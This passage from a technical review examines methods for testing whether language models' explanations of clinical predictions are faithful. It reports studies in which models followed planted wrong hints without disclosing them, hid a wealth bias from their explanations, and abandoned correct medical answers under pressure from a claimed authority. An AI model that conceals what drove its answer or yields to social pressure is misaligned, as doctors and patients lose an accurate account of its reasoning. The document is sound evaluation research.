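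In the medical part of their study, Matton and colleagues used 30 exam questions about diagnosis or treatment. They removed concepts from the questions instead of replacing them, because they couldn't easily judge whether a small change in a clinical value was meaningful. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 for faithfulness, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These results suggest that all three models' explanations were only partly faithful, but the 90% intervals were too wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude) to establish which model was best.

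One question concerned a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations cited it. Nearly all the explanations cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

The method can also reveal whether a model relies on a patient's social background. In a separate test of social bias, information about two men's wealth strongly influenced whether GPT-4o judged one of them incompetent, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. An evaluator could change the insurance or ethnicity listed for a patient in the same way.

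The main difficulty is that some measurements are related, as it is when masking one unit at a time. Matton and colleagues assume that one concept can change while the others stay the same, and acknowledge their method can fail when concepts are correlated. Changing HbA1c and fasting glucose together gives a fairer estimate of how much the model relies on blood sugar than changing either one alone.

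### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the evaluator adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model follows it and whether its explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added wrong hints to exam questions. The models usually followed them, and accuracy fell from about 90% to between 13% and 26%. Only Claude disclosed the hints, and it did so about half the time. It followed wrong hints about 80% of the time whether or not it disclosed them.

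The hint results are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the redaction results. The questions were otherwise the same, so the hint must account for nearly all of the fall in accuracy, and an explanation that doesn't mention it omits the main reason for the answer. How often the explanations disclosed the hint is less certain, because software searched them for set phrases and could have missed subtler mentions, and because the prompt asked for explanations of only two to four sentences.

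Leaving a cue out of an explanation makes the explanation unfaithful only if the cue affected the answer. In another test, Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, followed by a question with a different correct answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but the pattern had hardly influenced them.

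For a risk prediction, the hint should be something that could appear in a real record, such as "the practice nurse thinks diabetes is unlikely". The evaluator can run the model once with this line and once with the opposite opinion. The acknowledgement rate should include only patients whose predicted risk changes by more than the change threshold. A colleague's opinion can be useful evidence, so the model may be right to follow the hint, but its rationale is unfaithful if it gives other reasons and leaves the hint out. Mentioning the hint doesn't show that the rationale's other reasons are faithful.

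The concept scores for medical questions and the hint results both come from exam questions, which are short and have one correct answer. These results may not apply to risks estimated from years of records. Newer models have also replaced all six models that the two studies tested. The Cedar audit used a more recent model and real patients, but it tested masking, not hints. A hospital should therefore run its own hint test on the model it plans to use.

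### When the text explains another model's prediction

When a language model only describes the attribution scores for another model's prediction, hiding evidence from the language model would change the text but not the prediction. The evaluator therefore has to check that the text matches the scores, and that the scores reflect how the other model makes its prediction.

EviGen works this way, and Li and colleagues provide some evidence that its scores reflect what its prediction model relies on. When the model received only the five passages that integrated gradients ranked highest, its AUROC for death within a year was 0.868, almost the same as the full system's 0.871. With five passages chosen for their similarity to a list of known risk factors, the AUROC was 0.661. However, individual patients' predicted risks could have changed considerably without affecting the AUROC. Calculating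 a sufficiency gap for each patient would show whether they did.

Kamalov tested both links in the October 2026 dementia study, using records from 307 people with complete test results. He hid every combination of four costly items (brain MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid results and genotype) from the prediction model, then restored them to see what they would have changed.

To check the scores, Kamalov measured "phantom attribution", the share of total attribution given to tests the model never received, ignoring plus and minus signs. If cognition scores +8, MRI −2 and a missing PET scan +2, the phantom share is 2 ÷ 12, or 17%. The share averaged 12% to 23%, but rose to between 28% and 45% when all four items were missing. Of the five ways of handling missing results, adding a flag to mark each missing test gave the lowest share and was no less accurate than the others.

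A phantom share of zero can be an artifact of the calculation. One method replaced each missing test result with the average. When Kamalov compared patients with an average reference person, the missing tests scored exactly zero because the filled-in values were identical to the reference values. When he used a sample of real participants as the reference instead, the method's phantom share was 18%.

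Kamalov treats all phantom attribution as unfaithful because a missing test provides no information about the patient. This is debatable, since the prediction model did use the filled-in value and the attribution score may describe its calculation correctly. The mistake is to present that value as a finding about the patient, and a label such as "PET result assumed to be average" would correct it.

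Kamalov had three open Qwen2.5 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 write 51,200 reports, and checked the text. When the prompt did not state which tests were missing, the open models acknowledged only 48% of them. When the prompt named the missing tests, this rose to 88%, and the share of claims that cited a missing test as evidence fell from 2.1% to 0.1%. But when patients had complete results, 3% of the free-text reports wrongly described a test as missing. This never happened when the models filled in a fixed template.

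Errors about whether a factor raised or lowered the risk were more persistent. About 86% to 88% of the open models' claims about direction agreed with the scores, whatever the prompt. Sending faulty claims back for correction did not help, probably because the checking software missed most direction errors. Kamalov discovered the missed errors only by having stronger language models check a sample of the reports. Larger models made fewer direction errors, and the text tended to have more errors when the scores had more phantom attribution.

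The reports also stated whether getting a missing test would change the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points, which could help a doctor decide what to order. Only 27% to 41% of these statements were correct at first. Kamalov then compared each statement with the effect of restoring the test and returned the wrong ones for revision. Accuracy rose to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for Claude. This correction requires the test result, so a clinic couldn't use it for a patient who has never had the test. The clinic could instead run the prediction model on a range of plausible results and have the report state how far the risk would move.

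## Why consistent language-model explanations can still be unfaithful

A language model can give the same reasons for an answer in every run and never mention a factor that influenced it. In the nursing-job example from Matton and colleagues, gender strongly affected GPT-3.5's choice, but none of its explanations over 100 runs mentioned gender. Comparing the explanations only with one another would not have revealed this omission.

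An evaluator can measure the consistency of explanations by running the same record repeatedly, rewording it, challenging the model's answer, or comparing different models. The result depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as the same explanation.

### Similar wording and shared evidence

Suppose Model C explains the running patient's 30% risk in three runs:

- "Her HbA1c of 6.2%, her BMI of 33 and her mother's diabetes put her at high risk."
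- "Her blood pressure of 146/90, her smoking and her age put her at high risk."
- "Glycated haemoglobin is in the prediabetic range, with obesity and maternal type 2 diabetes."

The first two are almost the same sentence but share no evidence units, so their Jaccard overlap is 0. The first and third share few words but cite the same three units, so their overlap is 1.

Many studies compare the wording instead. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how closely two embeddings point in the same direction (1 means exactly the same direction). Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) show in *LExT*, a framework for scoring medical explanations, that this measure can score poor explanations too highly. A blank explanation scored 0.31 against an expert's, and a jumble of text about software scored 0.88 against an explanation of pain relief for rib fractures.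 LExT therefore multiplies the similarity by a weight based on shared medical terms, which reduced the second score to 0.

Their consistency score has a different weakness. It is 1 minus the variance of five similarities, each comparing the explanation from one run of the model with the expert's. In one example, the similarity fell from 0.87 in the first run to 0.32 in the fifth, when the model wrote gibberish. If the other four runs had all scored 0.87, the consistency score would still be about 0.95, because numbers between 0 and 1 never have a large variance.

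### Six models on 150 exam questions

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (September 2026) measured consistency and faithfulness on the same questions. They gave six language models 150 questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams. Each model had to write its reasoning, list its key clinical concepts and choose an answer. The researchers then calculated three scores:

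- The Explanation Stability Index is the average embedding similarity between reasoning texts. Each model answered each question 10 times at a temperature of 0.7, which gives 45 pairs of texts.
- The Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited concepts that change the answer when removed. The researchers deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again.
- The Perturbation Stability Score is the share of reworded questions that get the same answer as the original. GPT-4o-mini wrote three paraphrases of each question.

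| Model | Similarity of reasoning texts | Overlap of cited concepts between runs | Runs giving the usual answer | Cited concepts that changed the answer | Paraphrases with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.14 | 92% | 25% | 84% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 83% | 28% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.66 | 0.11 | 92% | 33% | 86% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 91% | 13% | 86% |
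| MedGemma | 0.84 | 0.07 | 96% | 23% | 90% |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.79 | 0.03 | 73% | 28% | 49% |

The reasoning texts were similar from run to run, but the cited concepts overlapped little. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Across all models, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Faithfulness scores tended to be lower when a model answered a question more consistently, with a correlation of −0.47. Faithfulness averaged 0.21 for correct answers and 0.40 for wrong ones.

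Bolla and colleagues conclude that accuracy, consistency and agreement between models are misleading signs of faithfulness. They suggest a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut and adding a plausible explanation afterwards. They are right that consistency doesn't establish faithfulness. But their results don't show that most of the cited concepts did not influence the answers, or that consistent answers come with worse explanations.

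The 8.8% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Two runs of the same model overlapped by about 7% on average across the six models, so two different models shared about as many concepts as two runs of one model. The researchers don't describe any step for matching synonyms, so "hypoparathyroidism" and "low parathyroid hormone" may have counted as different concepts.

### Answers that change by chance

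*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* does not describe a control for answers that change when nothing has been removed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, warns against omitting such a control because identical inputs can produce different answers and explanations.

OpenBioLLM gave its usual answer in 73% of runs, so two runs of the same question would give different answers at least 27% of the time. Removing a concept it cited changed its answer 28% of the time. The two figures are 9% and 13% for MiniMax, and 4% and 23% for MedGemma. The paper doesn't give the temperature for the removal test. If it was also 0.7, random variation between runs could explain nearly all of OpenBioLLM's changed answers but only a small part of MedGemma's.

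In the researchers' own example, GPT-4o-mini answered a question about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and removing three of the five concepts it cited changed the answer. Two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, were the model's conclusions rather than findings in the case, so it is unclear what there was to remove. The model also changed its answer on one of the three paraphrases of this question, so the changes may simply reflect uncertainty about the answer.

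### Why secure answers get low scores

Even without random variation, a test that counts changed answers would favor uncertain ones. Suppose removing a concept lowers the probability of the model's usual answer by 10 percentage points on each of two questions:

| | Secure answer | Uncertain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the usual answer, full question | 95% | 55% |
| Probability of the usual answer, concept removed | 85% | 45% |
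| Chance of a different answer, full question | 5% | 45% |
| Chance of a different answer, concept removed | 15% | 55% |

The concept matters equally in both cases, yet the faithfulness score would average 0.15 for the first question and 0.55 for the second. If the evaluator always took the most probable answer, the scores would be 0 and 1. At least part of the negative correlation between consistency and faithfulness therefore comes from how faithfulness is scored, and finding out how much would require rerunning the unchanged questions.

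The same arithmetic could explain why wrong answers scored higher than correct ones, since models are usually less sure of their wrong answers. It could also explain why scores rose with difficulty, as they did for MiniMax, which scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models take shortcuts on easy questions, but an easy question may also contain several clues that each point to the answer.

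Bolla and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their limitations, noting that redundant cues can remain after a concept is removed. They recommend removing several concepts together in future work.

### Two results that each suffice

The running patient's HbA1c of 6.2% and fasting glucose of 113 mg/dL both indicate prediabetes. Suppose either is enough for Model C to recognize raised blood sugar, and the clinic offers a prevention programme to anyone with a risk above 20%. Model C's rationale cites both results and her mother's diabetes. Masking them produces these invented figures:

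| Items marked "unknown" | Predicted risk | Offered the programme? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Yes |
| HbA1c | 28% | Yes |
| Fasting glucose | 29% | Yes |
| Family history | 29% | Yes |
| Family history and fasting glucose | 28% | Yes |
| HbA1c and fasting glucose | 13% | No |

Masking any single item leaves the decision unchanged, so a test that counts changed answers would give the rationale a score of 0. But masking both blood sugar results together lowers the predicted risk by 17 points. The rationale is right about blood sugar but wrong about family history, and masking one item at a time doesn't reveal this difference.

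Replacing a result has a different effect from hiding it. In the earlier concept test, changing her HbA1c to 5.3% lowered the predicted risk by 12 points, because a normal result is evidence against diabetes. If the HbA1c is marked "unknown" instead, the glucose result is still enough to indicate raised blood sugar.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each part of a prompt by how much information it adds to the rest of the prompt, and prove that two exact duplicates both score zero. They consider this an advantage, because repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important. But it makes the score a poor test of a rationale. In their example, two people both tell a walker to turn left, and Sengupta and colleagues say the first person should get the credit. If the second person's advice is an exact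 duplicate, however, their formula gives neither person any credit.

Shapley values handle duplicates better. Here they would give HbA1c 9 of the 17 points and fasting glucose 8. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same problem in teams of AI agents. In one case, three agents had contributions of 3, 11 and 0, but removing them one at a time gave 0, 8 and 0.

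Palacios and colleagues found a similar pattern in real patient records when they tested Cedar. Masking one citation rarely mattered, but masking the top ten together did.

### Masking groups and recording probabilities

A better test masks groups of related items and records how far the probability moves:

1. Before reading any rationales, group the units that carry much the same information, such as the two blood sugar results.
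2. Run the unchanged record several times to measure how much the prediction varies by chance.
3. Mask each cited unit alone, then mask its whole group, and record the change in probability each time.
4. Mask uncited groups of the same size for comparison.

If masking each item alone has little effect but masking the group has a large one, the evidence is redundant and the rationale may well be faithful. If both effects are small, as for family history, the cited item probably had little influence. The comparison in step 4 matters because masking enough of any record will eventually change the prediction.

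This takes more computation when the model gives an answer without its probability, because the evaluator has to estimate that probability from repeated runs. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% on one question takes about 290 runs of each version. Averaging over many questions requires far fewer runs per question, but the result then describes the model in general rather than the explanation for one patient.

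Some evidence suggests that checking only whether a model's answer changes is good enough for comparing models. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted words into classification questions and checked whether the explanations of 75 models mentioned the words that mattered. They scored faithfulness as the correlation between a word's effect and its appearance in the explanation. Scores based on changed answers accounted for 92% of the variation in scores based on probabilities. However, this result may not carry over to removal tests, which are hampered by redundancy that inserting a new word largely avoids. A test based on changed answers would also miss a fall from 30% to 21% in our example patient's risk, which would matter to her doctor but would not cross the clinic's cut-off.

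The correlation also improves on the score in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* by including words that the explanation leaves out. A model can't score well by repeating the whole question, and it scores worse if it doesn't mention an influence. Siegel and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models were consistently more faithful. This finding is compatible with that of Bolla and colleagues, who compared correct with wrong answers within each model. Together, the two findings give little reason to distrust a model for being accurate.

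### Challenging the answer

Clinicians question advice, so an evaluator should also test whether a rationale changes when someone doubts it. In the procedure from *Are You Sure?* (2023), the model answers a question, a simulated user writes something like "Are you sure?", and the evaluator compares the model's final answer with its first. The challenge contains no new information about the patient, so it gives the model no reason to change the prediction or the evidence behind it.

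*A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, applied this idea to predictions of death in hospital. Using intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database, the researchers asked language models to explain a risk prediction and state whether they agreed with it, then expressed doubt. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often reversed their position. Models trained to reason at length also reversed theirs, but less often.

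Such a reversal suggests that the model's initial agreement had little to do with the patient, because the doubt changed neither the record nor the prediction. The researchers also found that the language models relied heavily on the prediction rather than the true outcome, which they believe makes the explanations less faithful. That conclusion is less convincing, because an explanation of a prediction should follow the prediction even when it turns out to be wrong, and nobody knows the outcome when a doctor reads the explanation. Relying on the prediction is a fault only when the model is judging whether to agree with it.

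The wording of a challenge strongly affects whether a model keeps its answer. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, challenged nine models for three rounds after they had correctly answered medical questions. GPT-4o abandoned 16% of its correct answers when the user only asked it to check again. This rose to 58% when the user claimed that another answer was safer, 63% when the user offered a plausible but false medical argument, and 96% when a "Chief of Medicine" disagreed. Averaged over all four kinds of pressure, the best model kept 92% of its correct answers and the worst kept 2%. Newer models may do better, and the study tested answers, not rationales, but a doubt test that uses only one kind of challenge could be misleading.

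A model that never changes its mind would pass all of these tests and still be useless when a doctor corrects it. *Certainty robustness* (2026) therefore defines the goal as a balance between consistency and adaptability. For the running patient, the evaluator could try three challenges:

- "Are you sure?"
- "A six-month course of prednisone can't affect blood sugar," which is false.
- "The HbA1c result belongs to another patient," which the evaluator also corrects in the record.

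The risk and the cited evidence should stay the same after the first two changes. After the third, the risk may barely fall because the glucose result is still there, but the rationale should stop citing HbA1c.

### Similar reasoning on similar cases

In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Nisarg Patel (2026) compared rationales across patients to test whether language models reason in similar ways about clinically similar cases, as experienced doctors should according to theories of medical expertise. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, diagnosed 50 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three prompts, producing 750 texts. GPT-5.4 converted each text into a graph linking findings to the diagnoses they supported or counted against.

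Graphs for similar cases had an average similarity of 0.475, compared with 0.472 for dissimilar cases. Accuracy made no clear difference either. When two models diagnosed the same case, their graphs had a similarity of 0.488 if both were right and 0.484 if both were wrong.

Nisarg Patel's own checks show that these numbers reflect little of the clinical content. About 89% of the similarity score came from the form of the graphs, such as the mix of link types. Another 11% came from treating two graphs as identical in a category that both had left empty. Shared findings and diagnoses contributed about 0.3%. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels still scored 0.466, while two graphs extracted from the same text scored 0.825. In the matching comparison, similar cases scored 0.456, slightly below the shuffled graphs. This score could hardly have detected a difference in reasoning between right and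 wrong diagnoses.

He then compared only the clinical content. The overlap was 0.0021 for similar cases and 0.0006 for dissimilar ones, a real but tiny difference. The measure was unreliable, since two extractions from the same text overlapped by only 0.43. When a different model did the second extraction, the overlap fell to 0.125, not much higher than the 0.088 that Bolla and colleagues found between different models. The two measures aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that inconsistent labels alone can make the same reasoning look very different. Evaluators should extract the evidence from some rationales twice and report the overlap, because that overlap limits how much agreement they can expect to find.

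Two people with kidney disease have different test results, so accurate explanations of their risks should differ. Low similarity between patients' explanations is therefore not a sign of unfaithfulness. However, according to the study, an audit of one typical patient's explanation may not apply to the next patient.

### Inconsistency as a warning sign

Consistency checks are easy to run because they require no masking and no access to the model's internals, and ten runs can reveal rationales that need a closer look. Contradictions are the most useful finding. Suppose Model C outputs a 30% risk before it generates its reasons, and the steroid prescription is described as raising the risk in one rationale and as irrelevant in another. At least one of those rationales must be wrong. If the two rationales only cite different risk factors, each may be accurate but incomplete.

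In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested disagreement between repeated answers as a warning sign in seven open models. It helped identify unreliable answers but missed errors that a model repeated confidently, which they consider the most dangerous. They recommend using disagreement to decide what to check first, and never treating agreement as proof that an answer is correct. A hospital could treat rationales the same way, sending contradictory ones for review and still running masking tests on the consistent ones.

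Some published faithfulness tests measure only consistency. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) shows that tests based only on a model's outputs can label it faithful when it is only self-consistent. The paper proposes comparing which inputs matter to the model's prediction with which matter to its explanation. This is more informative than comparing two texts, but it still measures agreement between two processes and doesn't check the explanation's claims.

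Rationales can be useful without being fully faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help others predict how they will behave when the input changes, but the benefit varied between datasets and between factors. In a task on breast cancer recurrence, explanations were most likely to be badly misleading when the researchers changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Changing the degree of malignancy, which affected the predictions most, did not make badly misleading explanations more likely. A doctor could reasonably give more weight to that model's explanations about malignancy than to those about radiation therapy, and a single consistency score would not have shown the difference.

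## How the choice of protocol changes the result

An explanation can look faithful in one study and unfaithful in another even when the model and the patients are the same. Researchers must decide how to define each score, what to replace hidden evidence with, which patients to train on, and who or what labels the rationales. Each decision has more than one defensible option, and different options can lead to opposite conclusions.

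### One name, several measurements

Palacios and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.08 for Cedar's explanations in type 2 diabetes, although masking only the top ten citations changed the predicted probability by 0.32. Under the standard definition, a score of 0.08 would mean that the cited evidence hardly affected the prediction.

Both figures are correct. Palacios and colleagues define comprehensiveness as the share of citations that change the probability by at least 0.10 when masked one at a time. They changed the definition because masking everything Cedar cites would remove most of the record.

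Cedar also reverses the scale for sufficiency. In the PyHealth comparison by Fan and colleagues, a low score is good, but Cedar's 0.95 is 1 minus the size of the change, so a high score is good. Putting Cedar's published figures directly into the PyHealth formula, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), would give 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, which looks like total failure. Using the comprehensiveness of 0.32 from the top-ten test and a sufficiency gap of 0.05 would give 0.32 × 0.95 = 0.30.

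Even that second figure isn't comparable with PyHealth's. Subtracting Cedar's sufficiency from 1 gives the average size of the change but not its direction. Cedar's comprehensiveness can't be converted at all, because it counts the citations that pass a threshold and discards the size of each change. Suppose masking HbA1c, body-mass index and fasting glucose separately lowers the example patient's risk by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, and masking all three together lowers it by 0.20. The standard score is 0.20, while Cedar's is 0.33 because only HbA1c, one of the three items, reaches the threshold. If masking HbA1c alone lowered the risk by 0.09, Cedar's score would be 0, but the standard score could still be 0.20.

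Evaluators can avoid this problem by publishing the predictions themselves for the full record, the record without the cited items, the cited items alone, and the record with each item masked separately. Readers can then calculate whichever score they need.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes another measure called faithfulness, which checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients pass by design. A program that divided the same total among the features at random would also pass, so this check can't show which features mattered.

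Agreement scores also depend on the formula used. In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, Rai, He and colleagues (2025) count the features that hold the same position in two lists, then divide by the number of distinct features across the two lists. The usual version divides by the length of one list. In their example, two lists of five contain seven distinct features, three of them in matching positions, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43, instead of 3/5, or 0.60.

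### What replaces a masked item

Every replacement value changes the record in some way beyond removing information:

| Replacement for HbA1c | What the model receives | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | An impossible result, or an average one if the data are standardized | Depends on how the developer scaled the data |
| Training average or median | A typical result | Little change for a patient who is already typical |
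| "Unknown" | A record with no HbA1c test | The model may react to the missing test |
| Another patient's value | A real result from the wrong person | Unlikely combinations, such as a high HbA1c with low glucose |
| The patient's own nearest result | An earlier or later HbA1c | Almost no change if the result is stable |

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (November 2026), Yeo, Kang and colleagues compared three of these rules on intensive-care records. They trained five models to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays of more than a week. For each explanation method, they hid up to half of the events it ranked highest and summarized the change in the prediction as one score, where higher is better. The table gives results for two of the models: STraTS, which reads each measurement as an exact number, and a "discrete"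 model, which first sorts measurements into ranges.

| Model and method | Event deleted | Training median | Patient's nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| STraTS, DynaMask | 0.252 | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| STraTS, integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.067 |
| STraTS, random | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Discrete, attention | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Discrete, integrated gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
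| Discrete, random | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

DynaMask, which learns a mask over the inputs, scored more than twice as high as any other method on STraTS when the researchers deleted events, but came fourth when they used medians instead. On the discrete model, attention beat integrated gradients only under deletion. The random baseline also changed with the protocol. On the discrete model, a score of 0.02 would be more than three times the baseline under deletion but slightly below it with medians, so a score is hard to interpret without the baseline for the same protocol.

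The choice of rule also affects how well Yeo and colleagues' own method scores. The method explains predictions through recurring patterns of measurements, and it had the highest score on four of the five models with nearest values, two with deletion and one with medians. They chose nearest values as their main rule because these keep the record most realistic, and they published all three sets of results. But using nearest values has a serious weakness for chronic disease. If a patient's creatinine has been high for days, replacing one high result with the next hides almost nothing, so the test can miss a model's reliance on creatinine.

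Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, showed that the way a test alters inputs can change which explanations score best, even for a linear model. Suppose the model's weights are 0.2 for HbA1c and 0.8 for blood pressure, and a patient's standardized values are 3 and 0.5. Setting each value to zero lowers the model's score by 0.6 for HbA1c and 0.4 for blood pressure, so explanations that rank HbA1c first score higher on the test. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 instead shifts the model's score by 0.1 for HbA1c and 0.4 for blood pressure, so explanations that rank blood pressure first score higher. Picard and colleagues proved that gradient × input and integrated gradients are optimal in the first case, while methods that use only the slope are optimal in the second.

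Tests on photographs also showed a trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic. A model's output on an unrealistic image may reflect the image's strangeness more than the missing evidence. Rankings varied much less across replacement rules in the "insertion" version of the test, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important parts first. But about 80% of the insertion score came from highly unrealistic images. A ranking can therefore stay the same under many replacement rules because the test has the same flaw under all of them.

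### When a missing test is informative

Doctors order tests for a reason, so the absence of a result can predict the outcome. In Rai and colleagues' lung cancer models, one input was whether the patient had had any blood test, and "Missing" was one of nine categories for smoking. Changing a heavy smoker's category to "Missing" substitutes whatever risk the model has learned for people whose smoking nobody recorded, rather than removing smoking from the prediction.

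Partial masking can also produce contradictory records. Palacios and colleagues gave their type 1 diabetes models summaries of continuous glucose readings, along with the number of readings and the share of time without data. If an evaluator hid the average glucose but left the number of readings, the model would receive a record with thousands of readings and no average.

It helps to mask a lab result such as "HbA1c 6.2%" in two ways. The evaluator can first replace the value with another realistic one, leaving the test in the record, and then remove the result along with every sign that the test took place. If only the second change affects the prediction, the model probably relied on the fact that someone ordered the test. An explanation that cites the value would then be misleading, even though it names the right test.

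### Weakening and deleting links in a graph

GNNExplainer and many similar methods test a link by scaling down its message. *NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shrinks the messages overall, and that the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. Halving a message cuts its squared size by 75%, so if the weakened links carry 40% of a layer's total squared message size, halving their messages reduces the total by at least 30% (0.4 × 0.75). The prediction may then change because the model receives unusually weak signals. Luo and colleagues found a clear shift in the model's internal state even when they masked links according to the known correct explanation, so poor explanations can't be the only cause.

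They propose replacing part of each message with random noise of matching size:

new message = √ρ × original message + √(1 − ρ) × noise

As ρ goes from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the original message), the expected squared size stays the same. On eight benchmarks, an explainer built on this idea found the known important links with average recall 8.67% above that of the best earlier method.

Replacing messages with random signals is a useful second protocol for graph-based models, but it shouldn't replace deletion in patient graphs. A real patient could have a record without a steroid prescription, but not one in which the prescription sends random signals. If both protocols rank the links the same way, the ranking is unlikely to be a result of deletion shrinking the messages.

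In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose a larger change, training new models to concentrate on the parts of the graph that an explainer marks as important. They then test these models on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. The explainer's score is the percentage gain in accuracy over a model trained without this guidance, so a rise from 0.70 to 0.77 gives a score of 10%. Their experiments covered 11,200 combinations of models and settings, using molecules and artificial graphs.

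Zhang and colleagues argue that a high fidelity score doesn't show that an explanation has found the true cause of the outcome. They are right, but a faithful explanation scores poorly on their own measure, as it does on the causal validity item in CLIX-M, if the model relied on something that doesn't cause the outcome, such as a patient ID number. Their measure suits researchers looking for causes of disease, but an evaluator checking one finished model still needs to mask that model's inputs.

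### Class imbalance and resampling

Most diseases are rare in the general population, so developers often rebalance their training data. Rai and colleagues tested how this affects explanations, using UK primary-care records from 8,412 people with lung cancer and about 1.39 million without it. They trained three types of model on sets of 13,460 patients. Half the patients in the reference set had cancer, and the share in the other sets fell in steps from 40% to 0.6%, as in the original data.

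The study compared each model's top ten features with those of the reference model for 100 test patients. For both SHAP and LIME, agreement fell as the imbalance grew. With the minority class at its original 0.6%, fewer than 10% of features held the same position in both lists. Two random top-ten lists drawn from the study's 27 features would score about 2% on this strict measure. For one patient with cancer, the LIME coefficient for age fell from 0.15 to 0.01, and the SHAP value for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05, which moved smoking from second place to third.

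Rai and colleagues conclude that class imbalance makes SHAP and LIME less reliable. The explanations changed, but so did the models, and each explanation may have been faithful to its own model. The number of cancer cases also fell, from 6,730 in the balanced set to 82 in the most imbalanced one, and a model trained on 82 cases will be unstable whatever the balance. Training on 82 people with cancer and 82 without would have helped separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having few cases, as would comparing two balanced models trained on different samples.

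Some of the shrinkage in the scores comes from correcting the predicted risks for undersampling. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that undersampling, which discards some patients without the disease, inflates these risks. If the true rate is 0.6%, a prediction of 80% from a model trained on balanced data corresponds to about 2.4% in the original population, and 50% corresponds to 0.6%. Suppose masking smoking lowers the model's prediction from 80% to 50%. The drop is 30 percentage points before correction but only 1.8 afterward, so under a 5-point threshold, smoking would count as important before correction but not after. The odds fall to a quarter either way, so for rare diseases evaluators should report changes in odds as well as in percentage points.

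The study tested only random undersampling. Some developers instead duplicate the rare cases or use SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by blending real ones, and these methods could affect explanations differently. Whichever method the developer chose, the evaluator should explain the model that the clinic will use, with its final calibration. The evaluator can use a balanced model as a convenient reference but shouldn't treat it as the correct answer.

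### Automated judges

Evaluators who plant a hint must decide whether each rationale acknowledges it, and when there are thousands of rationales, they usually use software for this. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three automated classifiers on the same 10,276 reasoning texts. The texts came from 12 open models answering general-knowledge and science questions, and in every case the model had switched from its original answer to the hinted one.

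The first classifier searched for 38 fixed patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and rated 74.4% of the texts as faithful. The second added a panel of three language models, which voted on texts without a match, and rated 82.6% as faithful. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the text gave the hint as a reason for the answer and rated 69.7% as faithful.

| Measure | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
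|---|---|---|
| All texts | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Hints that appeal to an authority's or user's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Hints that reveal how a grader will score the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st of 12) | 68.3% (7th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |

Most of the disagreement on opinion hints comes from texts like "The professor suggested B. After careful analysis, I also arrive at B." The pattern search counts any mention of the professor, but Claude often treated such a mention as incidental and marked the text unfaithful. For these hints, 883 texts passed only with the panel and 2 passed only with Claude, and agreement was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.06). Classifiers can also disagree on individual texts when their totals are similar. On grader hints, the two rates were only 2.9 percentage points apart, but the classifiers gave different labels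 to 19% of the texts.

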